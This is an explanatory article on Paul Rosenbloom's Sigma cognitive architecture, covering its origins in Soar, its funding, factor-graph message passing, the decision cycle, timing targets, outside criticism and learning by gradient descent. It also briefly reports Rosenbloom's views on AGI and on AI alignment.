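# The Sigma Cognitive Architecture of Paul Rosenbloom

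## From Soar to Sigma: what Rosenbloom set out to build

Sigma is a cognitive architecture, a computer program that provides the fixed mechanisms of a mind, to which people can add knowledge and skills. Paul Rosenbloom, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC), began it in 2008 and led a small group working on it for more than a decade. Researchers on cognitive architectures, a field between artificial intelligence and psychology, try to describe or build a complete mind, while most of their colleagues work on one ability at a time, such as vision or planning. Rosenbloom had already helped to create Soar, one of the best-known architectures. He began Sigma because he felt he could take Soar no further, and he built on what he thought Soar had got right.

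### The fixed part of a mind

A cognitive architecture is a hypothesis about which parts of a mind stay the same while its knowledge and skills change. Rosenbloom (2025), in *In Search of Insight*, a memoir of his research career, writes this as a rough formula: system = architecture + variations. The idea came from computer design. A computer's architecture includes its instruction set, the basic operations from which every program on that machine is built. The instruction set stays fixed while programs and data vary. In a mind, the fixed part might include the kinds of memory, the procedure for choosing an action, and the way experience alters memory. Knowledge of the rules of chess would be one of the variations.

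A cognitive architecture produces no behaviour until somebody adds knowledge to it, and it can then be hard to tell whether the architecture or the knowledge is responsible for it. Most cognitive architectures are also computationally universal, which means that with enough programming they can compute anything that any computer can. Showing that an architecture can perform some task is therefore weak evidence for the architecture. It also matters how much special machinery the task needed, and Rosenbloom's whole approach depends on this.

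### Soar

Soar began in the early 1980s at Carnegie Mellon University, where John Laird and Rosenbloom were doctoral students of Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. It combined Laird and Newell's program for general problem solving with a learning mechanism that Rosenbloom had designed to reproduce a regularity in human practice. The time T a person takes to perform a task falls with the number N of times they have performed it, roughly as T = BN^(−α), where B and α are constants, so each doubling of practice cuts the time by the same proportion.

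Soar's long-term knowledge consists of if-then rules. Its working memory describes the current situation, and all rules whose conditions match that description fire in parallel. The rules propose next steps, called operators, and create preferences among them. A fixed procedure then uses these preferences to select one operator. A problem space consists of the situations the system could reach and the operators that lead from one to another. Soar solves a problem by searching this space for a path to the goal.

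Suppose Soar is stacking blocks and has two legal moves but no rule that favours either. Its selection procedure cannot choose between them, so it reaches an impasse. Soar then sets up a subgoal of finding the better move and works on it with the same rules and operators, perhaps by trying each move on an internal copy of the situation. If one move leads to the goal, Soar records a preference for it, which ends the impasse. Rosenbloom's learning mechanism, chunking, then turns this episode into a new rule. The rule's conditions are the features of the original situation that the reasoning depended on, and its action is to record the resulting preference. When a similar situation comes up, the rule fires at once and no impasse occurs.

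The early Soar thus had one form of long-term knowledge, one way to decide, one way to learn and one way to reflect on its own difficulties. Its developers got many search methods and several kinds of planning from these parts by adding suitable knowledge, without writing a planning module. By the early 1990s more than a hundred researchers were working with Soar.

### A dead end and a decade elsewhere

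Rosenbloom's group at USC's Information Sciences Institute spent much of the 1990s using Soar to control simulated helicopters, and the commanders who directed them, in military exercises. The application did well in large demonstrations for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), but in the memoir Rosenbloom describes himself at the end of it as "rather a basket case", ambivalent about the application and with his basic research stalled. He took a sabbatical to model emotion in Soar and made no real progress. More fundamentally, he could see no way to extend Soar while keeping it simple and elegant. Looking back, he thinks he was also stuck because Newell and Laird had set the large problems of his early career and he was not yet able to set one of his own, though he did not admit this to himself at the time.

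Rosenbloom left research on cognitive architectures for about ten years and explored new directions for the Information Sciences Institute, from robot teams to automated building construction. As part of this work, he took the lead in writing the proposal to the US Army that established USC's Institute for Creative Technologies in 1999, and this later mattered a good deal for Sigma. The institute was to bring computer scientists together with people from the film and games industries to make military training simulations more convincing. It planned to create virtual humans, computer characters that could interact face to face with trainees and with each other. USC offered him a leading role there, but he declined, partly because military simulation had contributed to his burnout. Several of his former colleagues joined and built the institute's first virtual humans on Soar.

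Rosenbloom arrived at the institute in 2008, on sabbatical and without research funding. He brought an idea from his years away, which was to combine a Soar-like architecture with methods other researchers had developed for reasoning about probabilities. The institute hosted him and added some unrestricted money. The Army's core contract with the institute then supported most of the work and, by his account, let him take Sigma in essentially any direction he thought it needed.

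The sums are on record. Rosenbloom (2019), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists seven outside awards that ran between November 2009 and December 2019 and fit the project:

| Funder | Years | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Army | 2009–2012 | Cognitive architecture for virtual humans | $795,671 |
| Air Force Office of Scientific Research | 2010–2013 | Situation assessment and prediction | $593,208 |
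| US Army | 2011–2015 | A new kind of architecture for virtual humans | $2,042,079 |
| Office of Naval Research | 2012–2014 | A social and cognitive graphical architecture | $794,609 |
| US Army | 2014–2018 | Sigma for emotional, adaptive agents | $2,165,473 |
| Office of Naval Research | 2015–2018 | Reasoning in Sigma about other minds | $896,517 |
| US Army | 2017–2019 | Humanlike social agents | $1,327,393 |
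| Total | | | $8,614,950 |

The four Army awards come to $6,330,616, nearly three-quarters of the total. Only two of the seven titles contain the name Sigma, so counting the other five as funding for the same programme is an inference from their dates and subjects. The total excludes a USC grant of $336,419 that began in 2008, two awards that started in the last weeks of 2019 (an Army continuation of $400,000 and Rosenbloom's $660,000 share of a DARPA project), and proposals still awaiting a decision. In the 1990s, his Soar group received $5.2 million over three years from a single award for simulated forces. Sigma was a modest project by that standard, but its funding was steady. Rosenbloom retired in 2022 and expected his own part in Sigma to end then, but he wrote that this time he did not feel he had reached a dead end.

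### Five lessons from Soar

*Paul Rosenbloom on Cognitive Architectures* is a 2013 interview by Luke Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. When Muehlhauser asked what Soar had taught him, Rosenbloom named five lessons.

Rosenbloom aimed for a unified architecture from the start. A researcher who perfects a single ability in isolation may reach a design that serves that ability well but doesn't work as part of a mind. Soar had mainly unified kinds of thinking, and Rosenbloom wanted Sigma to include perception, movement and emotion as well.

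Newell had also urged his students to "listen to the architecture", meaning that before adding a mechanism for a new ability, they should check whether existing mechanisms could combine to produce it. Many of Soar's most interesting results came about this way, and Rosenbloom wanted to keep the habit, though he relaxed it a little. Sigma could contain more than one form of a capability, so long as the variety came from a small set of very general mechanisms, and he preferred small variations on those mechanisms to new modules.

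A more practical lesson was that an architecture has to exist as a working program that runs fast enough for its designers to learn from complicated experiments.

The largest part of Soar that Rosenbloom carried directly into Sigma was its control structure of three nested loops. The innermost loop reacts, the middle one deliberates over choices, and the outer one reflects when deliberation gets stuck. Each loop is more flexible but slower than the one inside it. Soar also has chunking, which compiles the results of slow reflection into fast reactions, but Rosenbloom never found a version of it that worked in Sigma.

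The fifth lesson was that Soar's few uniform mechanisms were not enough even for thought, and fell further short for perception and emotion. For example, Rosenbloom, Laird and Newell had discovered that chunking could store facts as well as speed up problem solving, a surprising result that seemed to make a separate fact memory unnecessary. But Soar had to interrupt its other activities to store or retrieve facts this way, and a mind needs to do these things in parallel. Laird concluded that Soar needed more mechanisms. Soar kept its uniform design through version 8 but moved away from it with version 9, and the later architecture has separate memories for facts and for past episodes, with their own learning mechanisms, and a module for mental imagery. Rosenbloom concluded instead that Soar's mechanisms had been the wrong ones. He thought a more general set might cover the missing abilities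 and still be small.

The failure of the uniform Soar does not settle which of them was right, because it could mean that minds need many specialised parts, or that if-then rules are too narrow a foundation for a mind. Laird's choice at least worked as engineering, since Soar has remained in development for more than four decades. Rosenbloom says openly that his preference was partly a matter of temperament. He wanted a theory of mind to have the kind of beauty that physicists want from their theories. He mentions the standard objection that evolution may have left the brain a pile of improvised fixes, and he grants that beauty could mislead a designer of architectures. He replies that nobody will find an elegant architecture without looking for one before settling for less, and that the search does little harm while other groups try other approaches. This seems a good argument for having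 one Sigma in the field, but it does not make Sigma's design any more likely to be correct.

### Four aims and a hypothesis

The project had four stated aims by the time Rosenbloom, Demski and Ustun published the main account of the architecture, *The Sigma Cognitive Architecture and System* (2017).

Grand unification, the largest departure from Soar, means covering perception, motor control and emotion in the same architecture as thought. Generic cognition means using one architecture both to model human thinking and to build artificial minds that resemble it at some suitable level of abstraction. In practice, the group prioritized getting abilities to work and left close comparison with human data for later. Functional elegance, the successor to Newell's maxim, means that a broad range of abilities should arise from interactions among a few general mechanisms, which Rosenbloom likens to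 Newton's laws. Sufficient efficiency means running fast enough for the intended uses. The project's web page, the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Cognitive Architecture*, specifies at most 50 milliseconds per cycle of thought for a virtual human operating in real time.

The aims conflict. A general mechanism is often slower than one that does a single job, so elegance tends to reduce speed, and each ability that grand unification adds makes it tempting to write a special module. Efficiency is also the only aim with a number attached. There was no agreed way to count mechanisms or score elegance, so any judgement of progress toward elegance depends heavily on what one counts as a new part.

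To reach all four aims at once, Rosenbloom relied on what he called the graphical architecture hypothesis, which holds that the key to further progress is to combine the lessons of three decades of work on cognitive architectures with those of a separate three decades of work on graphical models. A graphical model is a network that breaks a large problem about many variables into smaller problems that each involve only a few. For twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient, a table giving the probability of every combination would need 2^20 entries, more than a million. If each fact depends directly on at most two others, and the dependencies do not run in a circle, a network of small tables can represent the same information with at most eighty numbers. Algorithms can then work out the consequences of new evidence by passing results along the network's links.

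These models attracted Rosenbloom because the same family of methods gives state-of-the-art algorithms for handling symbols, probabilities and signals such as sound. Soar's rules handled symbols well, but perception also requires probabilities and signals. He had another reason from before Soar, when he built an architecture called XAPS in which rules passed around numerical activation, loosely as neurons do. He found that without constraints on the numbers, XAPS could occasionally do something that looked like magic, but mostly nobody could control it. Probability theory is one way to constrain the numbers, because it defines what they mean and how they may combine. Rosenbloom finally saw how to build an architecture on this basis when he read a 2001 paper on factor graphs, a very general kind of graphical model.

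For several years the system had no name. Rosenbloom was not sure whether he was building one architecture or a toolkit for building many. He named it only when combining Soar's lessons with probabilistic reasoning turned out to narrow the options to a single line of designs.

The hypothesis is a strong claim about research strategy. A successful Sigma would show that architectures and graphical models can be combined to good effect. Showing that progress *depends* on the combination would also require evidence that other approaches fail, which building Sigma could not provide.

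### Sigma and artificial general intelligence

Rosenbloom told Muehlhauser that general human-level intelligence had been his main goal since he entered the field in the 1970s. Research toward this goal is now called artificial general intelligence (AGI). He had no precise definition of AGI, and this didn't bother him. He judged his progress by how many abilities an architecture could produce, and how simply and quickly it could produce them. He found AGI conferences more receptive to these criteria than traditional conferences.

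Muehlhauser asked how Sigma compared with three other designs, and Rosenbloom placed them along a line according to how many basic mechanisms they use. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, is at one end, with very few. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to the simpler ones and picks the action with the highest expected reward, but no real computer could run it in full. LIDA, an architecture by Stan Franklin with many distinct mechanisms, is at the other end. Rosenbloom put Sigma towards the AIXI end, near a less extreme architecture called DUAL, and said that it stopped short of AIXI for the sake of efficiency. The comparison is rough, since he declined to go into detail on any of the three and admitted that he did not know DUAL well. But it shows his bet that a program can keep much of AIXI's simplicity and still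 run at human speed.

Rosenbloom said in 2013 that he had no particular expertise on the consequences of AGI and was speculating. He questioned whether superhuman general intelligence is possible. Programs already beat people at specialised tasks, but some cognitive psychologists hold that evolution has made human thinking almost optimal for the general environment in which people live. If so, general intelligence may not be able to go far beyond the human level. (An optimum for human brains in human surroundings need not limit a machine with more memory and speed, and Rosenbloom added the qualifier "within certain limits".) Even then, he thought, AGI might supply endless systems as intelligent as the most intelligent person, or combine human-level generality with superhuman special-purpose tools. He guessed that people would then have to extend themselves, by genetic change or by merging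 with machines, or become marginal. He nevertheless objected to keeping such systems in permanent subjection, even though this left open the possibility that humanity would eventually be superseded. He doubted that anyone could guarantee their subjection, and he regarded it as a new form of slavery that would degrade both sides if the systems equalled or exceeded people in intelligence and other attributes.

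Ten years later his position had changed little. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (Rosenbloom, 2023), a draft dated June 2023, again doubts that there is enough room above human intelligence for machines to design ever better machines at an exponential rate, at least for more than a few generations. It defines intelligence as an approximation to an ideal, such as choosing the best action given what one knows. His doubt therefore implies that people are already fairly close to that ideal, but the draft does not measure how close. Rosenbloom also saw no reason to think that large language models were a major step towards such a runaway process. He granted that they were superhuman in breadth, but found that they lacked depth of reasoning and foresight. He deliberately considered only the basic models of the time, without reinforcement learning or other additions, so his assessment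 does not cover systems that have them. He worried that efforts to align AI with human goals could turn AIs into slaves, and he doubted that any adjustment made in advance could make a sufficiently intelligent agent safe in an open world. He preferred to build agents that understand what matters to others and to society, and that can act as "responsible members of society".

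## How Sigma represents knowledge, draws inferences and decides

To put the graphical architecture hypothesis into practice, Rosenbloom built Sigma in two layers. The upper layer, the cognitive architecture, has a language for describing what an agent knows and a fixed cycle of perceiving, reasoning and choosing. The lower layer, the graphical architecture, does the computing. Sigma translates everything written in the upper layer's language into one large graph, much as a compiler turns a program into machine instructions, and reasons by passing numerical messages around this graph.

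Some of the upper layer's distinctions disappear in the graph that implements it. For example, the upper layer separates working memory from long-term memory, as Soar does, but Rosenbloom explained in *Lessons from Mapping Sigma onto the Standard Model of the Mind* (2017) that they are just two regions of the graph. He considered the way the lower layer implements the upper one a major source of Sigma's functional elegance.

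### Factor graphs and messages

A factor graph represents a function of several variables as a product of smaller functions. It has a variable node for each variable, a factor node for each smaller function, and a link from each factor node to every variable its function uses. The project's papers illustrate this with

f(x, y, z) = y² + yz + 2xy + 2xz = (2x + y)(y + z)

*Controlling Synthetic Characters in Simulations* (Ustun, Rosenbloom and colleagues, 2018) misprints the third term as 2yz. One factor, f₁ = 2x + y, involves only x and y, and the other, f₂ = y + z, involves only y and z, so the graph is the chain x, f₁, y, f₂, z.

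The summary product algorithm uses this structure to work out what evidence about some variables implies for the others. Nodes exchange messages along the links, and each message is a function of the variable on that link. Two rules determine them:

- From a variable v to a factor f: m(v→f) = ∏ m(g→v), the product of the messages arriving at v from every linked factor g except f.
- From a factor f to a variable v: m(f→v) = Σ [f × ∏ m(u→f)], where u stands for each of the factor's other variables and the sum runs over all their values.

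The "summary" in the algorithm's name refers to this sum, which becomes an integral for continuous variables. Sigma can also take the maximum instead. Both rules leave out the message that came in along the same link, so a node does not get its own evidence back as if it were new. The results are exact if the graph has no loops. In a graph with loops, evidence can still return to its source, and the results are only approximate.

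Suppose that x is 3, z is 2, and y could be 0, 1 or 2. The message from x has the value 1 at x = 3 and 0 everywhere else, so when f₁ multiplies and sums, only the term for x = 3 survives and f₁ sends y the function 6 + y. In the same way f₂ sends y + 2. The node for y multiplies the two:

| y | From f₁: 6 + y | From f₂: y + 2 | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.18 |
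| 1 | 7 | 3 | 21 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 32 | 0.49 |

If f measures how well each combination of values fits what the system knows, the last column is the probability of each value of y.

Suppose that x is unknown and could be 0 or 1, while z is still 2. If f₁ sums over x, it sends y + (2 + y), which is 2, 4 and 6 for the three values of y, and the products are 4, 12 and 24. If it takes the maximum instead, it sends only the larger term, 2 + y, and the products are 4, 9 and 16. Summing gives the total weight of each value of y across all possible values of x, while maximising gives the weight of the single best combination that includes that value of y. Both methods pick y = 2 here, but they can disagree. If one option has two supporting cases worth 3 each and another has one worth 5 and one worth 0, summing picks the first option and maximising picks the second.

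### One format for symbols, probabilities and quantities

Sigma stores every function and message as a piecewise-linear function. It divides the space of possible values into rectangular regions, and within each region the function is constant or changes linearly. Sigma can therefore only approximate a smooth curve. Using more regions gives a closer fit but requires more computation.

Rosenbloom (2014), in the tutorial slides *The Sigma Cognitive Architecture/System*, gives a density function for the weight w of one kind of object. The density is 0.01w between 1 and 10, 0.2 − 0.01w between 10 and 20, and zero above 20, which makes a triangle with its peak at 10. Sigma also represents symbols with a function, by giving each symbol its own interval on a line and restricting the function's values to 1 for true and 0 for false. If the function can take any value between 0 and 1, the same intervals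 can hold probabilities.

A single function can mix continuous and discrete dimensions. In the Eight Puzzle, a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame with one empty space. Sigma represents the board as a function of two continuous spatial dimensions and one discrete dimension for the tile, with the value 1 wherever that tile lies. Sigma slides a tile by shifting the boundaries of the tile's region by one unit. A purely symbolic program would need a list of facts about which cells are next to each other.

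The shared format does not specify what its numbers mean. A value of 0.7 could be a probability, the usefulness of an action or the activation of a unit in a neural network, and in Rosenbloom's view its meaning comes from how the system uses it. Uncontrolled numbers had been the problem with his early architecture XAPS. The shared format does not control them either, so the control has to come from the declarations and knowledge that people write in the upper layer.

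### Predicates and conditionals

A predicate is a named relation with typed arguments. For example, Ustun and colleagues use Observed(object:object visible:boolean) to record which objects the agent can see. Each predicate has its own part of working memory, which holds a function over all combinations of its arguments' values. If the agent can see a shelf but not a door, the function for Observed is 1 for shelf and true, 1 for door and false, and 0 for the other two combinations. A perceptual predicate also has a buffer for incoming information, and a predicate can have a long-term function that Sigma adjusts as it learns.

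*The Sigma Cognitive Architecture*, the project's online tutorial, explains two choices a programmer makes when defining a predicate, which determine how Sigma treats its numbers. The first is whether each argument is universal or unique. Any number of a universal argument's values can hold at once, as in an ordinary rule system, while only one value of a unique argument is correct and the function is a distribution over the candidates. The second is whether the predicate is closed-world, so that anything unstated is false, or open-world, so that anything unstated is unknown. Traditional rules use closed-world predicates with universal arguments, and probabilistic networks use open-world predicates with unique ones, but Sigma also allows the other combinations.

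A conditional connects predicates and is Sigma's unit of long-term knowledge. Ustun and colleagues give this one, which keeps a record of what an agent has seen:

```
CONDITIONAL Seen
  Conditions: Observed(object:o visible:true)
  Actions: Seen-Objects(object:o)
```

The condition selects the part of Observed in which visible is true. This leaves a function of only the variable o, with the value 1 for the shelf and 0 for the door. The action passes this function to Seen-Objects. If Seen-Objects is a closed-world predicate, Sigma keeps the result after the shelf goes out of view.

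Information in this conditional flows one way, from condition to action. In a standard factor graph, messages travel along every link in both directions, and Rosenbloom added one-way links so that rules would work. If the link here were two-way, the value 0 for an object that the agent had not yet seen would flow back to Observed, and multiplying by it would erase the first sighting of any object.

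For probabilistic knowledge, Sigma uses patterns called condacts, which act as both conditions and actions and send messages in both directions. The colour probabilities in Rosenbloom's 2012 paper, *Towards a 50 msec Cognitive Cycle in a Graphical Architecture*, show why Sigma needs them. Tables are brown with probability 0.95 and silver with probability 0.05. Dogs are brown with probability 0.7, white with 0.25 and silver with 0.05. If the agent learns that an object is a dog, a message from type to colour predicts the object's colour. If it sees a brown object of unknown type, a message must go from colour to type. When tables and dogs are equally likely beforehand, normalising 0.95 and 0.7 gives probabilities of about 0.58 for a table and 0.42 for a dog. With only a one-way link from type to colour, the agent would still consider the two equally likely, however clearly it saw the colour.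 Adding a second one-way rule in the opposite direction would create a loop in which the agent could count the same evidence twice.

When two condacts bear on the same value, Sigma multiplies their messages, so either can rule the value out. Sigma combines actions differently because they are separate suggestions, and one should not rule out another. According to Rosenbloom's slides, Sigma takes the larger suggestion for a universal predicate. For a probability distribution, it uses P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), the chance that at least one of two independent events happens. With this formula, two actions that each suggest 0.5 give 0.75, whereas two condacts would give 0.25, before any rescaling. Sigma assumes independence because it has no record of how often the two events occur together.

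A conditional can mix all three kinds of pattern, and the mixture varied widely across three early test programs. Rosenbloom's Eight Puzzle program had 19 conditionals, with 62 conditions, 32 actions and no condacts. A navigation program had 25 conditionals, with 47 condacts, 4 conditions and 1 action. Only a small memory for facts used the three kinds in comparable numbers, with 12 conditions, 11 condacts and 3 actions. The language covered both rules and probabilistic networks, but the two larger programs each used almost entirely one or the other.

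### One cycle of thought

Sigma runs in cycles. Ustun and colleagues divide each into five phases:

1. **Input.** Sigma places new information from outside in the perceptual buffers.
2. **Graph solution.** Messages pass around the graph until they settle, which in the 2012 version meant that no new message differed from the previous one on its link by more than 10⁻⁷. Rules fire, memories come back and perceptions take shape, all in this phase.
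3. **Decision.** Sigma settles on particular values where a predicate calls for a choice. Most importantly, it selects an operator, usually the one with the highest rating.
4. **Learning.** Sigma makes small corrections to its long-term functions by gradient descent.
5. **Output.** Sigma carries out the selected actions in the outside world.

Most of what other architectures divide among modules happens in the second phase. In the navigation program, the agent used a single graph solution to interpret what it perceived, estimate where it was and compare the expected results of possible moves up to three steps ahead. Soar and ACT-R (another long-established architecture) relied on external modules to perceive acceptably well.

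A short run in the project's online tutorial illustrates the phases. An agent stands on the fourth of seven cells in a row and imagines moving left, moving right or staying put. In the first cycle, Sigma selects "left", but the agent is still on cell 4. In the second, a conditional applies that choice, moving the agent to cell 3, and Sigma selects "left" again. In the third, the agent moves to cell 2 and Sigma selects "none", so the agent stays there for the fourth cycle. It reaches cell 1 in the fifth cycle, and the run stops after the sixth. Choosing and applying a step takes two cycles because a conditional can apply an operator only after the decision phase has selected it.

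### Reacting, deliberating and reflecting

Sigma took its three levels of control, reaction, deliberation and reflection, from Soar. A reaction takes one cycle. Deliberation is a sequence of cycles in which Sigma selects and applies one operator after another. Reflection begins at an impasse, and Rosenbloom's slides list three kinds: Sigma has no acceptable operator, several operators tie for the highest rating, or the same operator stays selected for more than one cycle because Sigma cannot carry it out. A tie at the maximum rating of 1 is not an impasse, because that rating already marks an operator as best, so Sigma picks one of the tied operators at random.

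Sigma combines these impasses when it searches for a solution. As in Soar, a tie between moves leads to a subgoal of evaluating them. If Sigma cannot evaluate the moves directly from what it knows, it reaches a second impasse and opens another subgoal, in which it simulates a move to see how good the result is.

Sigma can often solve the same problem at different levels. In the ultimatum game, player A proposes how to divide three units with player B, who can accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. Sigma can play A reflectively, using nested subgoals to simulate B's choice for each possible offer. It can also play A reactively, using a probabilistic network that covers the offer, B's likely response and the reward in a single cycle. However, a person has to write that network, because Sigma has no working version of chunking to derive it from the slower, reflective method.

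### The fifty-millisecond target

The target of about 50 milliseconds per cycle comes from psychology. The quickest human responses take roughly this long, excluding the time for physical movement, and ACT-R, Soar and another architecture, EPIC, use the same value. But Sigma does so much work in one graph that a cycle can require thousands of messages. Rosenbloom measured cycle times in 2012 on a desktop computer with a 3.4 GHz processor. He treated the time per cycle as the number of messages multiplied by the time per message, and tried to reduce the number of messages.

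The first improvement was to reuse messages from the previous cycle. Sigma had been resetting all of them, because old messages in a loop can lock in an outdated answer. If two nodes keep sending each other 0, new evidence cannot change those messages, since anything multiplied by 0 is 0. Rosenbloom wrote a procedure that analyses the graph in advance to find which messages each change could affect, so that Sigma resets only those.

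The second was to send messages in a better order. Sigma now held a message back while messages from nearer the start of the graph that might alter it were still waiting. It sent all-zero messages first, because they cut off all further work downstream, and all-one messages last, because they carry no information.

| Task | Messages per cycle, before | Time per cycle, before | Messages per cycle, after | Time per cycle, after (estimate) |
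|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fact memory | 564 | 55 ms | 224 | 22 ms |
| Eight Puzzle | 1,459 | 872 ms | 602 | 301 ms |
| Navigation | 3,635 | 2,288 ms | 391 | 196 ms |

The last column shows the new message counts multiplied by Rosenbloom's rounded times per message, 0.1 milliseconds for the fact memory and 0.5 for the other two. The slowest task was originally 46 times over the target. Rosenbloom put the remaining gap at a factor of 6.25, though his rounded figures imply closer to six. The navigation program improved the most, even though it started with a partly improved message queue.

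He also simulated a parallel version that sends all waiting messages simultaneously. The total number of messages rose, but no task needed more than 76 rounds. At half a millisecond per round, a cycle would take at most 38 milliseconds, plus the time for communication between processors. Rosenbloom had not yet moved Sigma to parallel hardware, so the simulation shows only that Sigma could meet the target in principle.

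The group then worked on the other half of the problem, the time per message. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies lists a 2014 paper on efficient message computation by Rosenbloom, Demski and Ustun, and its web page for the project includes a sparse representation of piecewise-linear functions among the techniques they tried. Such a representation generally saves work by leaving out regions that have a default value, such as zero. Episodic memory was still a difficulty in 2014. Rosenbloom noted in his slides that any change to a function made Sigma reprocess all of it, so Sigma went through its entire episodic memory in every cycle. The amount of processing grows as an agent gains experience, which is awkward in an architecture for agents that learn continually.

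Speed was one of the project's four aims, but in 2017, after nine years of work, Sigma still ran more slowly than human thought on the complex tasks it was meant for. Rosenbloom acknowledged this, describing it as work in progress and noting that Sigma was younger than Soar and ACT-R.

### Exact answers and sum-product networks

Even with faster messages, the summary product algorithm is only approximate when a factor graph has loops, and exact methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Abram Demski, a member of the Sigma group, raised this problem in *Expression Graphs* (2015). He argued that factor graphs, on which Sigma is built, fail to support an important class of algorithms, and that sum-product networks do better.

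A sum-product network builds a complicated probability distribution by adding and multiplying simple ones. For example, the world might be in one of two conditions, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. In the first, events A and B occur independently with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and in the second with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3. The probability of both events is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.456. Replacing the numbers for B with 1 gives the probability of A, whether or not B occurs, as 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Ignoring unknown variables takes no extra search, however many there are, so exact inference takes time proportional to the size of the network. A network for a difficult problem may be enormous, but its size is known. Demski adds that a sum-product network can compactly represent any factor graph for which exact inference is practical.

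The group had brought these networks into Sigma by 2018. In a paper, Joshi, Rosenbloom and Ustun use them for exact and tractable inference within the architecture. This weakens Demski's objection, at least for problems that a network of reasonable size can represent.

### A criticism from cognitive robotics

Damgaard, Pedersen and Bak (2021), robotics researchers at Aalborg University in Denmark, wanted a common foundation on which different groups could build robot minds and reuse each other's work. In *Toward an Idiomatic Framework for Cognitive Robotics*, they approved of Sigma's four aims and its layered structure, in which a small core supports a wide range of abilities. But they thought Rosenbloom had fixed too much of the design by committing to factor graphs, one inference algorithm, the cognitive cycle, three levels of control and the programming language Lisp. They wrote that these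 choices might suit Sigma but would keep other researchers from using new methods.

They also argued that much of the upper layer is a side effect of limitations in the lower one. The algorithm needs the graph to stay fixed while messages pass, so Sigma must alternate between solving the graph and changing it, which produces the cycle. A single solution cannot branch or call itself repeatedly, so Sigma needs further levels of control. They regarded the one-way links as a simple device for controlling the flow of a program, and suggested that loops and recursion would be just as useful. As an alternative core, they proposed the probabilistic program, an ordinary program that can also make random choices and infer likely causes from results. Researchers could then write cycles and levels of control in it as optional patterns.

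The point about one-way links seems right. Damgaard and colleagues quote the Sigma group's admission that these links have "a less clear status concerning factor graph semantics", and all of Sigma's rules depend on them. The explanation of the cycle is less convincing, because Soar had a decision cycle and nested levels of control long before anyone combined them with factor graphs, and Rosenbloom took the 50-millisecond period from the timing of human behaviour. A cognitive architecture is also supposed to specify what stays fixed in a mind. A framework that can express almost any architecture is more useful for sharing software, but it yields fewer testable claims about minds.

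Rosenbloom was less attached to the algorithm than this criticism suggests. In 2012 he had already said that Sigma might eventually have to switch to more approximate methods, such as random sampling, as tasks became more complex. Damgaard and colleagues accepted that their proposal would usually give approximate answers too. They offered a framework and some preliminary work but did not build a rival architecture, so their paper does not show whether the added freedom would produce a faster or more capable mind. Lisp was also a practical obstacle, because in 2014 full use of Sigma required a paid version of one Lisp system, although the online tutorial later gave instructions for a free alternative.

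## How one learning rule serves many kinds of learning and memory

People write Sigma's conditionals, but Sigma learns many of the numbers in them from experience. A conditional or predicate can include a function, such as the colour probabilities for dogs and tables, which Sigma stores at a factor node in the graph. Sigma adjusts these functions slightly in the learning phase of each cycle. According to the project page of the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, all learning in Sigma happens this way, by gradient descent. A program using gradient descent calculates how a small change in each of its numbers would affect its error, then adjusts each number slightly to reduce that error.

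### Messages as gradients

Sigma gets most of this calculation for free, because the messages that reach a factor node during inference already contain the answer. Suppose a node stores the function f(x), and the messages arriving from the rest of the graph multiply to m(x). The sum

T = Σ f(x) m(x)

measures how well the stored function fits the current evidence. Raising f at one value of x by a small amount raises T by that amount times m(x). The incoming message is therefore the gradient of T, and m(x)/T is the gradient of its logarithm, which programs that learn probabilities usually try to increase. Rosenbloom (2014), in *Deconstructing Episodic Memory and Learning in Sigma*, cites 1995 work by Stuart Russell and colleagues for this kind of local learning. A textbook version of the step is

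new f(x) = f(x) + λ(g(x) − ḡ), with g(x) = m(x)/T

where λ is a small learning rate and ḡ is the average of g over all values of x. Subtracting the average keeps the probabilities adding up to 1.

In the earlier example, the colour probabilities for dogs were 0.70 for brown, 0.25 for white and 0.05 for silver. If the agent sees a white dog, m is 1 for white and 0 for the other colours. T is then 0.25, and g is 4 for white and 0 for the others, an average of 1.33 over the three colours. With λ = 0.01, white rises to 0.277, while brown falls to 0.687 and silver to 0.037. A silver dog would have produced a step five times as large, because silver was one-fifth as probable as white.

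If the agent cannot tell whether a white object is a dog, the message to the node includes that uncertainty, and Sigma spreads the learning step over the possible types. Sigma can therefore learn categories with or without being given the right answers. A programmer must still mark which argument of a function depends on the others, because the colour probabilities must add up to 1 separately for each type of object.

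According to Rosenbloom, by 2017 the group had used this mechanism to obtain classification, map learning, reinforcement learning, episodic learning and several other kinds of learning. Besides gradient descent, each also needs conditionals that deliver the right messages to the right nodes, and designing these took most of the ingenuity.

### Reinforcement learning from ordinary parts

In reinforcement learning, an agent uses rewards to learn which actions work best, even when the rewards come long after the actions. Rosenbloom's 2012 paper on building reinforcement learning from Sigma's existing parts won the Kurzweil Award for best paper at that year's conference on artificial general intelligence, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies.

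His first task was a row of cells in which the agent could move left or right, with a reward of 9 at cell 4, where each trial ended. Such an agent has to learn the reward at each location, the future value it can expect from there, and how good each move is. The central conditional looks at the step the agent has just taken and computes

backup value = discount × (reward at the new location + expected future value from there)

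Discounting makes a distant reward worth less than a near one. If the discount is 0.9 and only cell 4 carries a reward, stepping from cell 3 to cell 4 gives a backup value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Once Sigma has fully learned the value of cell 3, stepping from cell 2 to cell 3 gives a backup value of 0.9 × 8.1, or about 7.3. Over many trials, the value of the goal spreads back along the row.

Other conditionals send the backup value as a message to the functions for the previous location and the move the agent made there. Gradient descent then adjusts those functions as it adjusted the function for dog colours, because evidence that a location is worth 8.1 has the same form as evidence that a dog is white.

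Sigma also reuses an existing operation to add rewards. It stores a value as a probability distribution over possible amounts. To add a reward, it shifts the whole distribution along the number line, using the same operation that slides a tile in the Eight Puzzle. To discount a value, it shrinks the distribution.

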